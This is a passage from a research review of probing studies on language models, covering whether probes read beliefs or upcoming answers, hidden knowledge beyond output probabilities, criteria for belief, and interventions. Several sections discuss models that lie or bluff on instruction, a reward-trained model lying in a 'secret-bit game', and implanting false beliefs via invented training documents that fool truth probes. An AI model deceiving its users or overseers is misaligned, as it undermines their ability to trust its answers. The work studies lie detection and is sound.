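The probes could read both targets this time, but the final answer was much easier to predict. At layer 22, the probe for the next mention beat its baseline by 0.230, and the probe for the final answer beat its own by 0.628. The next-mention margin minus the final-answer margin was −0.398, with an interval from −0.459 to −0.336. Layer 31 gave almost the same difference.

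The comparison is not quite even, because the final answer is constant throughout a response while the next mention keeps changing. Even the best single letter for each question, guessed throughout the response, would have matched the next mention only 57.7% of the time. So the larger number doesn't mean that the activations contain more information about the final answer.

The probe nevertheless did more than copy recent text. Even before the model had referred to any option, the probe beat its baseline by 0.402, whereas repeating the most recently mentioned letter beat the baseline by only 0.175. The probe also predicted the model's answer rather than the correct one. On 102 questions the model got wrong, it gave the model's answer 79.8% of the time and the correct answer 11.5%.

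This makes it less likely that Boppana and colleagues' attention probes were only reading upcoming mentions. But Han and colleagues' two experiments differ in model, task, positions and probe type, any of which could explain why the result reversed.

To find out, Han and colleagues tested two models on both tasks with the same attention probe, but the attempt failed on DecisionDepth. In Qwen3.5-4B, only 2 of 12 probes for the next mention improved on their training data. In Qwen3-8B, one of these probes at each layer ended training with a higher loss than it started with. The researchers had decided in advance not to calculate results in such cases. The simpler probe had already found the next mention in Qwen3.5-4B on DecisionDepth, so the attention probe's failure there is weak evidence about what the activations contain.

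The comparison worked on MMLU, although the result for Qwen3.5-4B is exploratory because some training checks failed. In that model too, the final answer was easier to predict, by 0.356 at layer 19. The model therefore showed opposite patterns on the two tasks, which suggests that a difference between models isn't needed to explain the reversal. The task, the positions, the probe and the longer reasoning all remain possible explanations.

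The type of probe is a plausible explanation because linear probes on single tokens also failed in the Boppana study, but it can't be the whole explanation. Xu and colleagues used a small nonlinear probe on single tokens and found an early signal of the final answer on MMLU. But when the model had to work out whether a digit appeared an even or odd number of times, the same method found almost nothing until the end. In a model trained on these tasks, the probe gave the right answer a probability of 0.51 with one digit left to count and 0.97 after the last digit.

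The early signal on MMLU was also less accurate than the model's answers without reasoning. Xu and colleagues interpret the signal as a rough impression of the answer rather than the result of a plan.

### Has the model settled on an answer?

Han and colleagues' two probes can't show when a model reaches a view, because both predict something the model will do later. Forcing the model to answer partway through its reasoning comes closer to measuring its current view. In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) did this after every sentence of reasoning. Qwen3-4B's answer changed on only 32% of questions, and it wrote an average of 760 more tokens after the last change.

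*Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio and colleagues, 2026) found that models often settle on an answer within a single sentence, even on problems where they need the reasoning. Scalena and colleagues looked for the sentence that raised the model's confidence most, then altered a fifth of the numbers in the text before or after it. In gpt-oss-20b on competition maths, the answer stayed the same in 61% of runs when the earlier numbers were altered and 95% when the later ones were. The difference may be somewhat exaggerated, because the model could still use the intact earlier reasoning when the later numbers were altered, but had only the altered text when the earlier ones were.

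Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, found a different pattern for addition. Dalton forced three versions of Olmo-3-7B to answer at different points as they added four- and six-digit numbers. The models could often give the right sum before any reasoning, but their accuracy then fell sharply and recovered only near the end.

Dalton counts a model as committed once its forced answer is right and stays right at every later point. Halfway through the reasoning, no more than 18.8% of runs were committed for any combination of model and problem length. If a probe had found the right sum at the start, that would not have shown that the model had settled on it. But interrupting a model halfway through a calculation may also prompt it to give a partial result, so a wrong answer at that point doesn't show that the model had lost the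 right one. Scalena and colleagues point out that asking for an answer may also push a model to commit to one while it is still deliberating.

In *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared the probabilities a model gave to continuations meaning "yes" and "no" as it wrote, which let them measure its preference without making it answer. On simple arithmetic questions, Qwen3-4B's preference became stable an average of 17 to 31 tokens before the answer appeared. The preference tracked the model's eventual answer even when that answer was wrong.

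The experiments therefore separate different pairs of targets:

| Experiment | Next mention from eventual answer | Eventual answer from current view |
|---|---|---|
| Boppana and colleagues, probe alone | Only indirectly | No |
| Boppana and colleagues, with forced answers | Only indirectly | Partly |
| Han and colleagues, both tasks | Yes | No |
| Dalton | Not tested | Partly |
| Zhang and colleagues | Not tested | Partly |

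A model can settle on an answer it doesn't believe. If told to answer incorrectly, as in the bluffing game about capital cities, it could settle on a wrong option at once, and both the forced answers and the probe would then give that option from the start. The experiments on MMLU and GPQA-Diamond gave the models no reason to do this, so they probably believed most of the answers they settled on.

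## Does a probe know anything that the model's output probabilities do not show?

A model that answers "Yes" to two questions may be nearly certain about one and almost undecided about the other. The logit margin between "Yes" and "No" reflects this difference. If a probe only predicts the upcoming answer, it should add no information beyond this margin.

Comparing a probe only with the model's stated answers is too easy a test. Suppose a model judges whether four arguments are valid. Its margins for "Yes" over "No" are 3.6 and 3.1 for the two valid arguments and 2.8 and 2.4 for the two invalid ones. All four margins are positive, so the model answers "Yes" every time and is right half the time. Yet the margins rank both valid arguments above both invalid ones, which is an AUROC of 1. A probe that only copied the margin would seem to have found knowledge that the model's answers did not show.

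### An early comparison

*Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) compared linear probes with the probabilities that two older models, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, gave to possible answers. The probe's advantage depended heavily on the dataset. For GPT-J, the probe was 71.0% accurate on CREAK, a collection of true and false claims, compared with 50.4% for the model's own answers. On science questions the figures were 88.6% and 84.1%, and on yes-or-no questions from web searches they were 62.5% and 61.8%.

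Earlier papers had compared such gaps to deception. Liu and colleagues instead sorted the disagreements by how confident the probe and the model were. In some, the model was confident and wrong while the probe was unsure. In others, the two did well on different questions. Cases where both were confident and only the probe was right were rare, except on CREAK, where the probe also made many errors of its own. Much of the probes' advantage came from better calibration, meaning that answers they gave 70% confidence were right closer to 70% of the time. A weighted average of the probe and the model scored 90.5% on the science questions, higher than either alone, so each had some information the other lacked.

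The probe also had an unfair advantage because it learned from labelled examples, while the model answered without any. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 XL on correct answers, its direct answers beat the probe by 6.9 percentage points on the science questions and 4.0 on CREAK, though the probe stayed 1.7 points ahead on the web searches.

An accuracy near 50% is ambiguous too. GPT-J may have been unable to distinguish true claims from false ones on CREAK, or it may have leaned towards one answer regardless of the claim. The AUROC of the margin can show which of these happened.

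### A model that always says yes

In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) gave models a list of premises and a candidate conclusion, and asked for a YES or NO on whether the conclusion followed. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid, and the rest each differed from a valid one by a single edit, usually one that reversed its meaning. The arguments had 30 logical structures, and the researchers always tested the probe on a structure left out of its training.

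Qwen3-0.6B, the smallest model, answered YES to all 1,200. Here are its results and those of two larger models from the same family:

| | 0.6B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of free replies | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy when restricted to YES or NO | 50.0% | 92.3% | 94.3% |
| AUROC of the margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUROC of the probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| Accuracy with a corrected threshold | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |

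The smallest model's margin was therefore a good indicator of validity, even though its answers were useless. A model restricted to the two words outputs YES whenever the margin is above zero. The margins were higher for valid conclusions, but all of them were positive, with an average 4.6 standard deviations above zero, so the model always answered YES.

The correction replaces the zero threshold with a single number τ, so the model answers YES when the margin exceeds τ. Villuri and colleagues fitted τ on 29 of the 30 structures and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for each structure, and the value was always close to 2.93. That threshold would classify all four arguments in the earlier example correctly, since 3.6 and 3.1 are above it and 2.8 and 2.4 are below. The AUROC stays the same because changing the threshold doesn't reorder the margins. Using the median margin as the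 threshold worked equally well, although that requires knowing that half the conclusions are valid.

Putting four worked examples in the prompt had nearly the same effect. It moved the average margin to 0.01 standard deviations above zero and raised accuracy to 81.9%, while the margin's AUROC rose only from 0.880 to 0.893.

The 8B model's free replies were worse than the 4B model's for a more mundane reason: 113 of them contained neither YES nor NO.

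Most of what looked like hidden knowledge in the smallest model could thus be read from its output probabilities. The probe still did better than those probabilities by 0.076, but its lead was only 0.010 and 0.008 in the two larger models. The 95% interval for the 8B model's lead barely excludes zero.

### Three reasons for an uninformative answer

Villuri and colleagues use the margin and the probe together to work out why a model's answers carry no information:

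| Explanation | Margin AUROC | Probe AUROC | Does a new threshold help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The threshold is misplaced | High | High | Yes |
| The output direction misses the verdict | About 0.5 | High | No |
| No verdict is linearly readable | Low | Low | No |

The smallest model mainly illustrated a misplaced threshold. A speech model shows more clearly that the output direction can miss information in the activations. In *Separating Decision-Rule Misalignment from Readout-Coverage Limitations in Speech Language Models*, Peng and Nuchged (2026) asked models which of four emotions a speaker was expressing. On one set of recordings, the model Phi-4-MM was right 27.9% of the time, barely better than guessing. The best linear rule they could fit to its scores for the four options reached 35.4%, while a linear probe on the full activation reached 72.2%. In *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction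 Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, Park, Pyun and Jo (2025) likewise attribute wrong answers to a mismatch between the directions that encode knowledge and those that produce the prediction, and they narrow the gap by aligning the two.

Some failures do not fit the table. When Villuri and colleagues had the 4B model reply "B" for a valid conclusion and "A" for an invalid one, its margin had an AUROC of 0.03 under one ordering of the options. The model separated valid from invalid conclusions almost perfectly but gave them the wrong letters, and changing the threshold cannot correct that.

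A maze task was built for the case where the model gives no readable verdict. It also addressed a weakness of the logic task, which is that an edited conclusion can sound implausible on its own. A probe that never saw the premises still had an AUROC of 0.817, compared with 0.962 for one that did. Plausibility may therefore account for some of the probe's lead over the margin, because training on edited conclusions could teach the probe how they tend to read. It can't account for everything the probe detects, because on edits that swapped the roles of two things in a sentence, the probe without premises fell to 0.592, while the one with premises scored 0.915.

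In the maze task, an ant follows moves such as "move 3 units left", and the candidate answer states where it ends up. Each wrong position is the correct endpoint of another maze, so the position alone doesn't show whether the answer is correct, and a control probe given only the position scored exactly 0.500. With four to six moves, the smallest model's margin scored 0.538 and the probe scored 0.581. With two or three moves, which the model could partly follow, the margin scored 0.587 and the probe scored 0.704.

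The gap between the probe and the margin is therefore not always large. Although 0.704 is still a weak signal, the short mazes are better evidence than the logic task that a probe can read something the margin lacks, because the gap is wider and plausibility can't explain it.

### A larger gap on factual questions

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) found in *Inside-Out* much more information inside models than in their output scores. They asked three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters about 1,700 questions on authors, spouses, manufacturers and record labels. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question, added the correct one if it was missing, and paired every right answer with every wrong one. For each question, they measured a model's knowledge under a given score as the share of pairs in which the right answer scored higher. This is the same as AUROC, except that ties count as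 failures.

One study compared a linear probe with three output scores: the probability of generating the answer, the same probability adjusted for length, and the probability of replying "True" when asked whether the answer is correct. The last score, a self-judgement, was the best of the three in every setting. The probe's relative improvement over it averaged 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. On the logic task, the probe's relative advantage over the margin was about 9% for the smallest model and under 1% for the largest.

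One question was which company makes the Volvo B58. It is a bus, but BMW makes an engine called the B58. Gemma's scores were:

| Answer | Correct? | Probability of generating it | Probability of "True" | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | About 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | About 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
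| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | About 0 | About 0 | 0.002 |
| Pairs ranked correctly | | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

A misplaced threshold can't explain this gap, because the comparison depends only on how the answers are ranked. If Gemma had the same bias toward "True" for every answer, the ranking wouldn't change. A bias that differs between answers, such as a tendency to accept famous names, could still explain part of the gap. Gekhman and colleagues define hidden knowledge as knowledge that no function of the output probabilities can match, but they could test only three such functions, and they trained the probe, but none of these functions, on labelled answers.

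The probe's training labels don't separate correctness from the model's usual answer, because the correct examples were answers the model gave by default and the incorrect ones were sampled with a lot of added randomness. But the results suggest that the probe learned to do more than recognise the usual answer. It gave BMW, by far the most likely answer, a score of only 0.024. And on 9% of the questions, it ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

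The probe ranked Volvo Buses first as the maker of the B58 but gave that answer a probability below one half, which does not establish that Gemma believes it. The practical benefit was also small. Choosing the sampled answer that the probe scored highest raised average accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%, while choosing the one with the highest generation probability raised it to 22.3%.

### What the text of an answer gives away

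When a model writes freely, its answer may contain visible signs that it is wrong, and a probe that reads activations from the answer can detect those signs. Villuri and colleagues also had models write conclusions instead of judging them. For the 4B model, ten features of the visible text, such as its length and format, predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.947, compared with 0.818 for the probe. The models mostly failed by writing fragments and half-finished conclusions, which can be identified from the text alone.

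Several popular tests of factual error make this even easier by putting both a correct and an incorrect answer in the prompt, as *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) points out. On one of them, HaluEval, a simple measure of word similarity reached 0.98. On HaluBench, where models wrote their own answers, that measure was at chance, but two supervised probes reached about 0.91. This result favours probes, though a classifier trained on the text would be a stronger baseline than a fixed similarity measure. On RAGTruth, another set of freely written answers, all 22 detection methods scored between 0.43 and 0.57.

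The labels used to score a detector can also make it look better than it is. Many studies count an answer as correct if it shares enough words with a reference answer, but this overlap depends partly on the answer's length. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) replaced these labels with a language model's judgements, which agreed better with people's. With the new labels, the AUROC of one method based on activations fell from 0.873 to 0.669 on Mistral's answers to search questions. Simple measures of answer length roughly matched much more complicated detectors.

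A fair test for written answers needs a baseline that combines everything visible. Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, built one from the prompt, the text of the answer, its format, the token probabilities and the agreement between repeated samples. They then measured how much the activations added. In the recall task, a model had to name the catalogue number of a software weakness or attack technique, and the researchers counted numbers that don't exist as errors. The other task was multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity. These are the AUROCs for detecting errors:

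| Model and task | Output baseline | Activations alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, recall | 0.9712 | 0.9148 | 0.9752 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, recall | 0.9889 | 0.9438 | 0.9905 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, multiple choice | 0.7689 | 0.7916 | 0.8075 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, multiple choice | 0.8221 | 0.8292 | 0.8498 |

The probe adds almost nothing on recall, even though its results look most impressive there. The catalogue number alone predicted Qwen's errors with an AUROC of 0.9826. On multiple choice, the activations added more, but how much depended on the baseline. Llama tends to explain its choice, and including the full explanation in the baseline reduced the gain from 0.060 to 0.039.

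Reading activations before the answer appears avoids some of these problems, but the difficulty of the question could still explain a probe's success. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) trained a probe on activations from the first 48 tokens of a model's reasoning about logic puzzles, using only attempts that had not yet stated an answer. The probe predicted whether the eventual answer would be correct with an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for token probabilities. But a separate language model, fine-tuned to make the same prediction from the text of those 48 tokens, reached 0.770.

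In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) used probes on one model's activations to predict a different model's errors on the same questions. In most cases these probes did about as well as probes on the second model's own activations, presumably because the same questions are hard for both models. When the researchers looked only at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong, probes on a model's own activations had an advantage of about 5% on factual questions and none on maths. So a model's activations contain some information about its own factual errors that another model's activations lack, but most of a probe's success at predicting errors doesn't depend on that information.

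### What it means to beat the margin, or tie with it

A probe that beats the margin uses information that the two output scores don't contain, but this is a weak test. Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026), in *What do your logits know?*, showed models a picture and asked whether it contained a particular object, such as a blue sphere. The activations also revealed the colours and number of the other objects, which the scores for "Yes" and "No" mostly did not. The scores of more tokens revealed more, including what the sphere was made of. Whether a probe finds information missing from the output therefore depends on how many output scores the researcher includes.

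The model may also not use the extra information when it answers. Peng and Nuchged paired recordings of the same speaker saying the same words with different emotions. They swapped the part of the activation that encoded emotion outside the output directions, and the swap usually had little effect on the model's answer.

A probe that reads only the model's answer could still outperform the margin. If later layers add noise to the answer, or push every answer towards "Yes" by varying amounts, a probe on a middle layer could read an earlier, cleaner version. The probe gave the correct verdict on 63.4% of the 82 conclusions that the 4B model misjudged, while a perfect predictor of the model's answers would have been wrong on all of them. This may be weaker evidence than it looks that the probe reads more than the answer, because a second noisy reading of the same answer would also correct some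 of the mistakes in the first.

A tie is just as hard to interpret. Nothing in the task pushed the 4B and 8B models to lie about logic, so their margins probably reflected what they represented as valid. Even a probe that read beliefs perfectly could hardly have improved on an AUROC of 0.98. The near-tie shows that researchers can get these models' judgments on such questions without a probe, but not how the probe would perform if the models lied.

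In the secret-bit game, if the reward-trained Gemma's margins were about the same size for allies and rivals, their AUROC for the true bit over all trials would be about 0.5, because the lies would cancel the honest answers. No threshold on the margin could then match the probe trained on both kinds of trial, which scored 1.000 even on the lies. But that probe may only have been detecting a copy of the bit from the prompt.

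## What would make an internal state a belief, and can interventions show it?

In this report, an internal state counts as a belief only if the model uses it. Most experiments so far have tested only whether a probe can decode the truth from the activations, not whether the model uses the decoded information. Some researchers doubt that language models have beliefs at all.

### Can a text predictor have beliefs?

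Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, argue that whether language models have beliefs is largely an empirical question. They reply to two sceptical papers. Bender and colleagues called language models "stochastic parrots" that stitch likely words together without any model of the world. Murray Shanahan argued that a bare language model only predicts which words follow which, so its internal mechanisms can't be sensitive to truth.

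Levinstein and Herrmann think this confuses a system's goal with how it reaches that goal. An investor may care only about profit, but still needs accurate beliefs about companies to make money. Similarly, a model that predicts the next word of an article about Australia may do better if it represents Canberra as the capital.

This shows that beliefs could be useful to a language model, but not that it has any. Levinstein and Herrmann accept that some environments put no pressure on a system to form true beliefs, or any beliefs. They also leave open whether the variables a model uses to predict text amount to a model of the world.

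They also argue, separately, that an accurate probe may not be reading beliefs. Suppose someone forecasts share prices by asking an uncle who is always wrong and reversing his answers. The forecasts are accurate and depend entirely on the uncle, but they aren't the uncle's beliefs, because he buys shares according to his own predictions. A researcher who flips a probe's sign to match an answer key may be doing the same thing.

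### Four conditions for a belief

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) propose four conditions for calling an internal representation a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. They treat each condition as a matter of degree. They don't discuss answer-reading probes, but we can work out how such a probe would do on each condition.

Accuracy means the representation is mostly right about things the model should know. An answer-reading probe easily meets this criterion when the model is sincere, but it fails if the researcher includes questions the model knows the answer to but lies about, as in the secret-bit game.

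Coherence means that the representation is logically consistent and doesn't depend on wording. If it marks a statement as true, it should mark the negation as false. Levinstein and Herrmann found that probes trained on LLaMA-30B's activations failed this test. At the last layer, the probes classified 82.6% of simple scientific statements correctly, but only 40.8% of negated ones. Adding the original statements and some negated sentences about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated scientific statements to only 52.6%.

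A probe that reads a model's answers is as coherent as those answers, which may be very coherent. Lying can make them inconsistent. A model that mechanically gives the wrong answer will say "Yes" to "Is Sydney the capital of Australia?" and "No" to "Is Sydney or Canberra the capital?" But a model that sticks to a story in which Sydney is the capital will say "Yes" to both, and the probe will pass a coherence test.

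Uniformity means that the same decoding method works across subjects. A probe that reads the model's predicted answer could meet this condition better than one that reads its belief, since "Yes" is the same word whether the question is about cities or chemistry. Marks and Tegmark found different truth directions for affirmative and negated statements, which Herrmann and Levinstein count as weak evidence against uniformity. They call the condition pragmatic. A model that stored its beliefs in many different ways might still track the truth, but researchers would struggle to read those beliefs.

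An answer-reading probe fails the last condition, use, even if the model never lies. The representation has to influence the output as a belief would, in combination with goals and other information. When asked whether Canberra is Australia's capital, an honest model that believes it is should say "Yes" and a bluffing model should say "No", while the same belief should make a travel assistant send a diplomat to Canberra. A representation of an upcoming "Yes" affects the output only by producing that reply.

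Use is also the hardest condition to check. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that more accurate beliefs would help a model both tell the truth and deceive, so we can't predict how a change in belief will affect its behavior without knowing its goal.

### Is there a single set of beliefs to find?

All four conditions assume that one representation of truth may lie behind the model's answers. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) reject this assumption in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*. They argue that a chatbot plays a character, usually a helpful assistant, and that there is no authentic voice behind it, only "role-play all the way down". Their paper is mainly about base models, which have not been trained to behave like assistants.

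They illustrate this with the game of 20 questions. A person asks a chatbot to think of an object and then tries to guess it. At the end, the chatbot names an object that fits all its answers. If the person regenerates that reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that fits just as well, because it never settled on one and only kept its answers consistent.

On this view, the ordinary assistant is also a character, and its opinions are no more the model's real beliefs than those of a conspiracy theorist the model plays. A probe that follows the conspiracy theorist's opinions therefore hasn't missed the model's real belief.

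The example tells us less about how a model handles facts than about how it handles invented secrets. Nothing in the game makes one object a better answer than another, whereas a model's training data strongly supports Canberra over Sydney as Australia's capital, and most characters would draw on that data. In the persona tests, one probe usually ranked true replies above false ones whichever character the model played, which suggests that the characters share some information about what is true. Shanahan and colleagues could accept this and still deny that the shared information is a belief, since an encyclopedia also contains information without believing it.

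Some philosophers raise a different objection because they see belief as a pattern in behaviour. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) describes the work of Donald Davidson, who imagined an interpreter working out what people believe only from what they say and do. If belief is only a pattern in behaviour, a model could believe that Canberra is the capital of Australia without any direction in its activations representing this. And if its behaviour changes completely from one prompt to the next, there may be no fact about which answer it believes.

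Chalmers notes that this approach has lost ground to theories that also consider internal mechanisms. He distinguishes dispositional beliefs, which someone holds even when asleep, from occurrent judgements, which are active at a given moment. In a neural network, the weights would encode dispositional beliefs and the activations occurrent judgements. A probe reads activations, so it can detect only occurrent judgements. If a bluffing model answered "No" without activating what it knows about Canberra, a probe would find no belief, though the model could still give the right answer to another prompt.

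Chalmers also insists that interpreting a system means identifying its attitude to a claim as well as the claim itself. The system might believe the claim, suppose it, want it to be true or intend to make it true. In these terms, representing an upcoming "No" is closer to intending to say no than to believing that the answer is no.

He suggests using broader versions of belief and desire to avoid the argument about whether AI systems have minds. In this broad sense, even a thermostat represents the current temperature and has a target. Most theories of what such a state represents rely on what it carries information about and what it goes on to affect. A probe provides evidence of what information the state carries, but evidence of what the state affects requires an intervention.

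### The intervention test

Chalmers describes a network that researchers trained on the board game Othello. A probe could read from the activations whether a given square held a black or a white tile. When the researchers changed the activations from the pattern for black to the pattern for white, the network made moves that suited a white tile. This is much better evidence than the probe alone that the network represents the board and uses that representation.

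Herrmann and Levinstein imagine a similar test for belief. Someone going out in the rain asks a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. A researcher pushes the model's activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false. If the model now recommends the newspaper, this suggests it was using the belief about umbrellas to choose.

The same idea can separate beliefs from upcoming answers. Suppose every prompt begins with the claim that Canberra is the capital of Australia, followed by one of five requests. The researcher pushes the activations over the claim towards "false" and leaves everything else alone. These are the outcomes we would expect from a model that knows its capitals:

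| Request | No push | Push on an answer feature | Push on a belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the claim true? | Yes | No | No |
| Explain your verdict. | Evidence for Canberra | "No", with reasons that don't fit | Evidence for another city |
| Where do countries put their embassies in Australia? | Canberra | Canberra | Another city, such as Sydney |
| Bluff: mislead me about whether the claim is true. | No | No | Yes |
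| Is Paris the capital of France? | Yes | Possibly No | Yes |

The first request can't distinguish the two, because both pushes produce "No". The bluff is the most informative, since a model that no longer believes the claim will try to mislead by saying "Yes". The question about Paris tests whether the push has just made the model say "No" to everything.

Many published interventions test only the first row. Herrmann and Levinstein cite one by Marks and Tegmark, who altered activations along a truth direction and measured how the probabilities of "True" and "False" changed. A change shows that the direction affects the verdict, but an answer feature would affect it too.

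Pushing along the probe's direction may also change both the belief feature and the answer feature. In the two-feature model from earlier, a probe trained on sincere answers has the direction au + cv. If a = 1 and c = 2, a push along it moves the answer feature twice as far as the belief feature, so it could reverse the reply while leaving the belief almost intact. In the secret-bit game, the direction that tracked the truth better had less influence on the replies.

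Real changes to what a model represents may also affect only some of the relevant outputs. Chalmers describes a study in which researchers edited a middle layer of a model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The edited model advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome, as we would expect if its belief had changed. But when a prompt began "Rome has a tower called", the model did not continue with "the Eiffel Tower".

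### Features that move the probe and features that move the model

A probe's direction usually combines many smaller features, and the model may rely on only some of them. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, separated these features in Gemma-2-9B. The model judged factual statements under an instruction to answer deceptively, and the probe they studied still distinguished true statements from false ones, with an AUROC of 0.98.

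They used a sparse autoencoder to express each activation at layer 20 as a combination of 16,384 features. This splits the probe's score into a sum:

$$w \cdot h \approx \sum_i f_i\,(w \cdot d_i)$$

Here f_i is how active feature i is, and d_i is its direction. They ranked the features by the size of w · d_i, which measures how closely each one lines up with the probe, and then by how much a small change in each feature would change the logit margin between "True" and "False". The two rankings shared only 2 of their top 16 features, and 12 of their top 100.

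Tiwari and colleagues then removed sets of 16 features and counted how often the model's reply changed:

| Features removed | Replies changed | Relative shift in the probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| Most aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.164 |
| Largest effect on the margin, by estimate | 5.4% | 0.055 |
| High in both rankings | 12.1% | 0.049 |
| Largest contribution to the probe's score | 17.6% | 0.399 |
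| Random | 0.8% | 0.002 |

Tiwari and colleagues chose the fourth set of features for both their alignment with the probe and their activity. This set changed twice as many replies as the best-aligned features did, though it changed the probe's score less. It did best because a well-aligned feature has little effect if it is rarely active. Removing the probe's entire direction changed 18.1% of replies, so the direction does affect what the model says, but the probe's weights alone don't show which parts of the direction are responsible.

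Logistic regression makes the problem worse. When the researchers varied the penalty on large weights, the probe's training accuracy stayed between 98% and 100%, but its 30 most important features changed almost completely between the weakest and strongest penalties.

### Why a changed answer may only be a biased one

In a run with 800 statements, removing the 16 features that were high in both rankings changed 86 replies from "True" to "False" and only 4 from "False" to "True". Accuracy fell from 40.3% to 33.0%. Tiwari and colleagues conclude that the features control the output, but that removing them pushes it towards "False" instead of making the model honest.

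The counts overstate the imbalance because the model initially said "True" to 710 of the 800 statements. It changed 12% of its "True" replies, compared with 4% of its "False" replies. The model also wasn't lying very consistently, because a model that always lied would have had an accuracy of zero.

The results fit more than one explanation. If the features carry a belief that the statement is true, removing them should make an honest model say "False" more often and a lying model say "True" more often. This model did some of each. Based on the accuracy figures, about 74 of the 90 changes replaced a correct reply with a wrong one. That could happen if the researchers removed a belief the model had been honestly reporting, or if they added a general bias towards "False" and the model's correct "True" replies were the easiest to change. The study can't distinguish these explanations because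 it recorded only the one-word verdict. Questions that depend on the statement's truth without asking for a verdict might distinguish them.

### Why an unchanged answer proves little

An intervention may leave the reply unchanged even if the model uses the representation. The simplest reason is that a reply changes only when the margin between the answers crosses zero. If the margin for "Yes" over "No" is 6 and the intervention lowers it by 4, the model still answers "Yes". In the sparse-feature study, no replies changed in two of the twelve categories of statement, which Tiwari and colleagues attribute to large margins. Reporting the change in the margin would avoid this problem.

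Effects can also cancel out. As the researchers removed more of the features that ranked high on both lists, the share of changed replies rose to 31% with 96 features removed, then fell to 10% with all 126 removed. The last 30 pushed the margin in the opposite direction. Testing only the full set would have greatly underestimated the effects of the features in it.

Models may also store the same information more than once, as in the secret-bit game. And a push may come after the model has used its belief to choose a reply. A null result is therefore more convincing if the researcher has confirmed that the information is gone and that a similar push at the same layer can change other behaviour.

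All these results come from one layer of one model, and the autoencoder reproduces its activations only approximately.

### What happens when the user asks again

Researchers can also change the conversation and track a frozen probe's output. Tran did this in *Not One Belief* and found that a correctness probe's score rose even when Qwen2.5-7B kept a wrong answer.

A belief shouldn't behave this way, since being asked a question again is hardly evidence that a wrong answer was right. The rise was just as large when the model repeated its answer word for word. The score fell by 0.35 when a user persuaded the model to abandon a correct answer. After such persuasion attempts, the probe's AUROC for correctness dropped from 0.848 to 0.649.

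Tran compared the probe with three other measures of confidence on the same conversations. When the user asked again, the model's stated confidence fell by 0.10 on average, the likelihood of its answer rose by 0.14, and the probability it gave to its answer being true hardly changed. When the user insisted on a wrong answer, that probability fell by 0.26, much more than the other measures. Tran argues that measures that change so differently can't all be estimates of one underlying belief.

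The conclusion is sound, but one of the four could still be a good estimate. The self-assessed probability of being true is a candidate, since mere repetition did not affect it and its AUROC for correctness stayed near 0.86 after persuasion. However, it is a self-report, so it would not help if the model were lying.

Another possible explanation for the probe's behaviour is that any second answer shifts the activations in a way that raises the score. Tran tested this by fitting probes to shuffled labels. On Qwen2.5-7B, their scores stayed near zero, so the rise there is specific to the real probe. On three other models, between 29% and 59% of the shuffled probes matched the real one in at least one test. Tran didn't alter any activations, so the study doesn't show whether the model uses the information this probe decodes.

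### How deep does a belief go?

Another approach is to give a model a new belief and see how far it spreads. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tried to implant 24 false beliefs in Llama 3.3 70B, such as that cakes should bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. They used three methods: a persuasive system prompt, direct edits to the model's weights, and training on tens of thousands of invented documents that treat the claim as true.

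They measure belief depth in three ways. The first is generality, or whether the model applies the claim in tasks that don't mention it. For example, they asked the model to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for bakeries, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. The second is robustness, or whether the claim survives criticism and debate. The third is whether the model represents the claim internally like a fact it already knew.

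Prompting and training on the documents both changed the model's behaviour in the indirect tasks, while the direct edits mostly failed to. Over several turns of debate, models trained on the documents usually defended the false claims, but prompted models often gave them up. Slocum and colleagues conclude that the prompts hadn't changed what the model believed.

Standard truth probes did not detect this difference. With either method, they mostly classified the false claims as true and the real facts as false. If the prompted model didn't believe the claims, the probes must have been detecting something else, such as what the prompt presented as true or what the model would say in that context. This is strong evidence that a standard truth probe can classify a claim as true when the model is only going along with it.

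This argument depends on accepting robustness as a mark of belief, though. A reasonable person who held a false belief would also give it up when someone pointed out the contradictions. The prompt may have changed the model's belief until the debate changed it back.

The training documents didn't always produce a consistent belief either. One model learned that gravity follows an inverse cube law and used that law to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. The model therefore meets the condition of use when solving problems but not when criticising the text.

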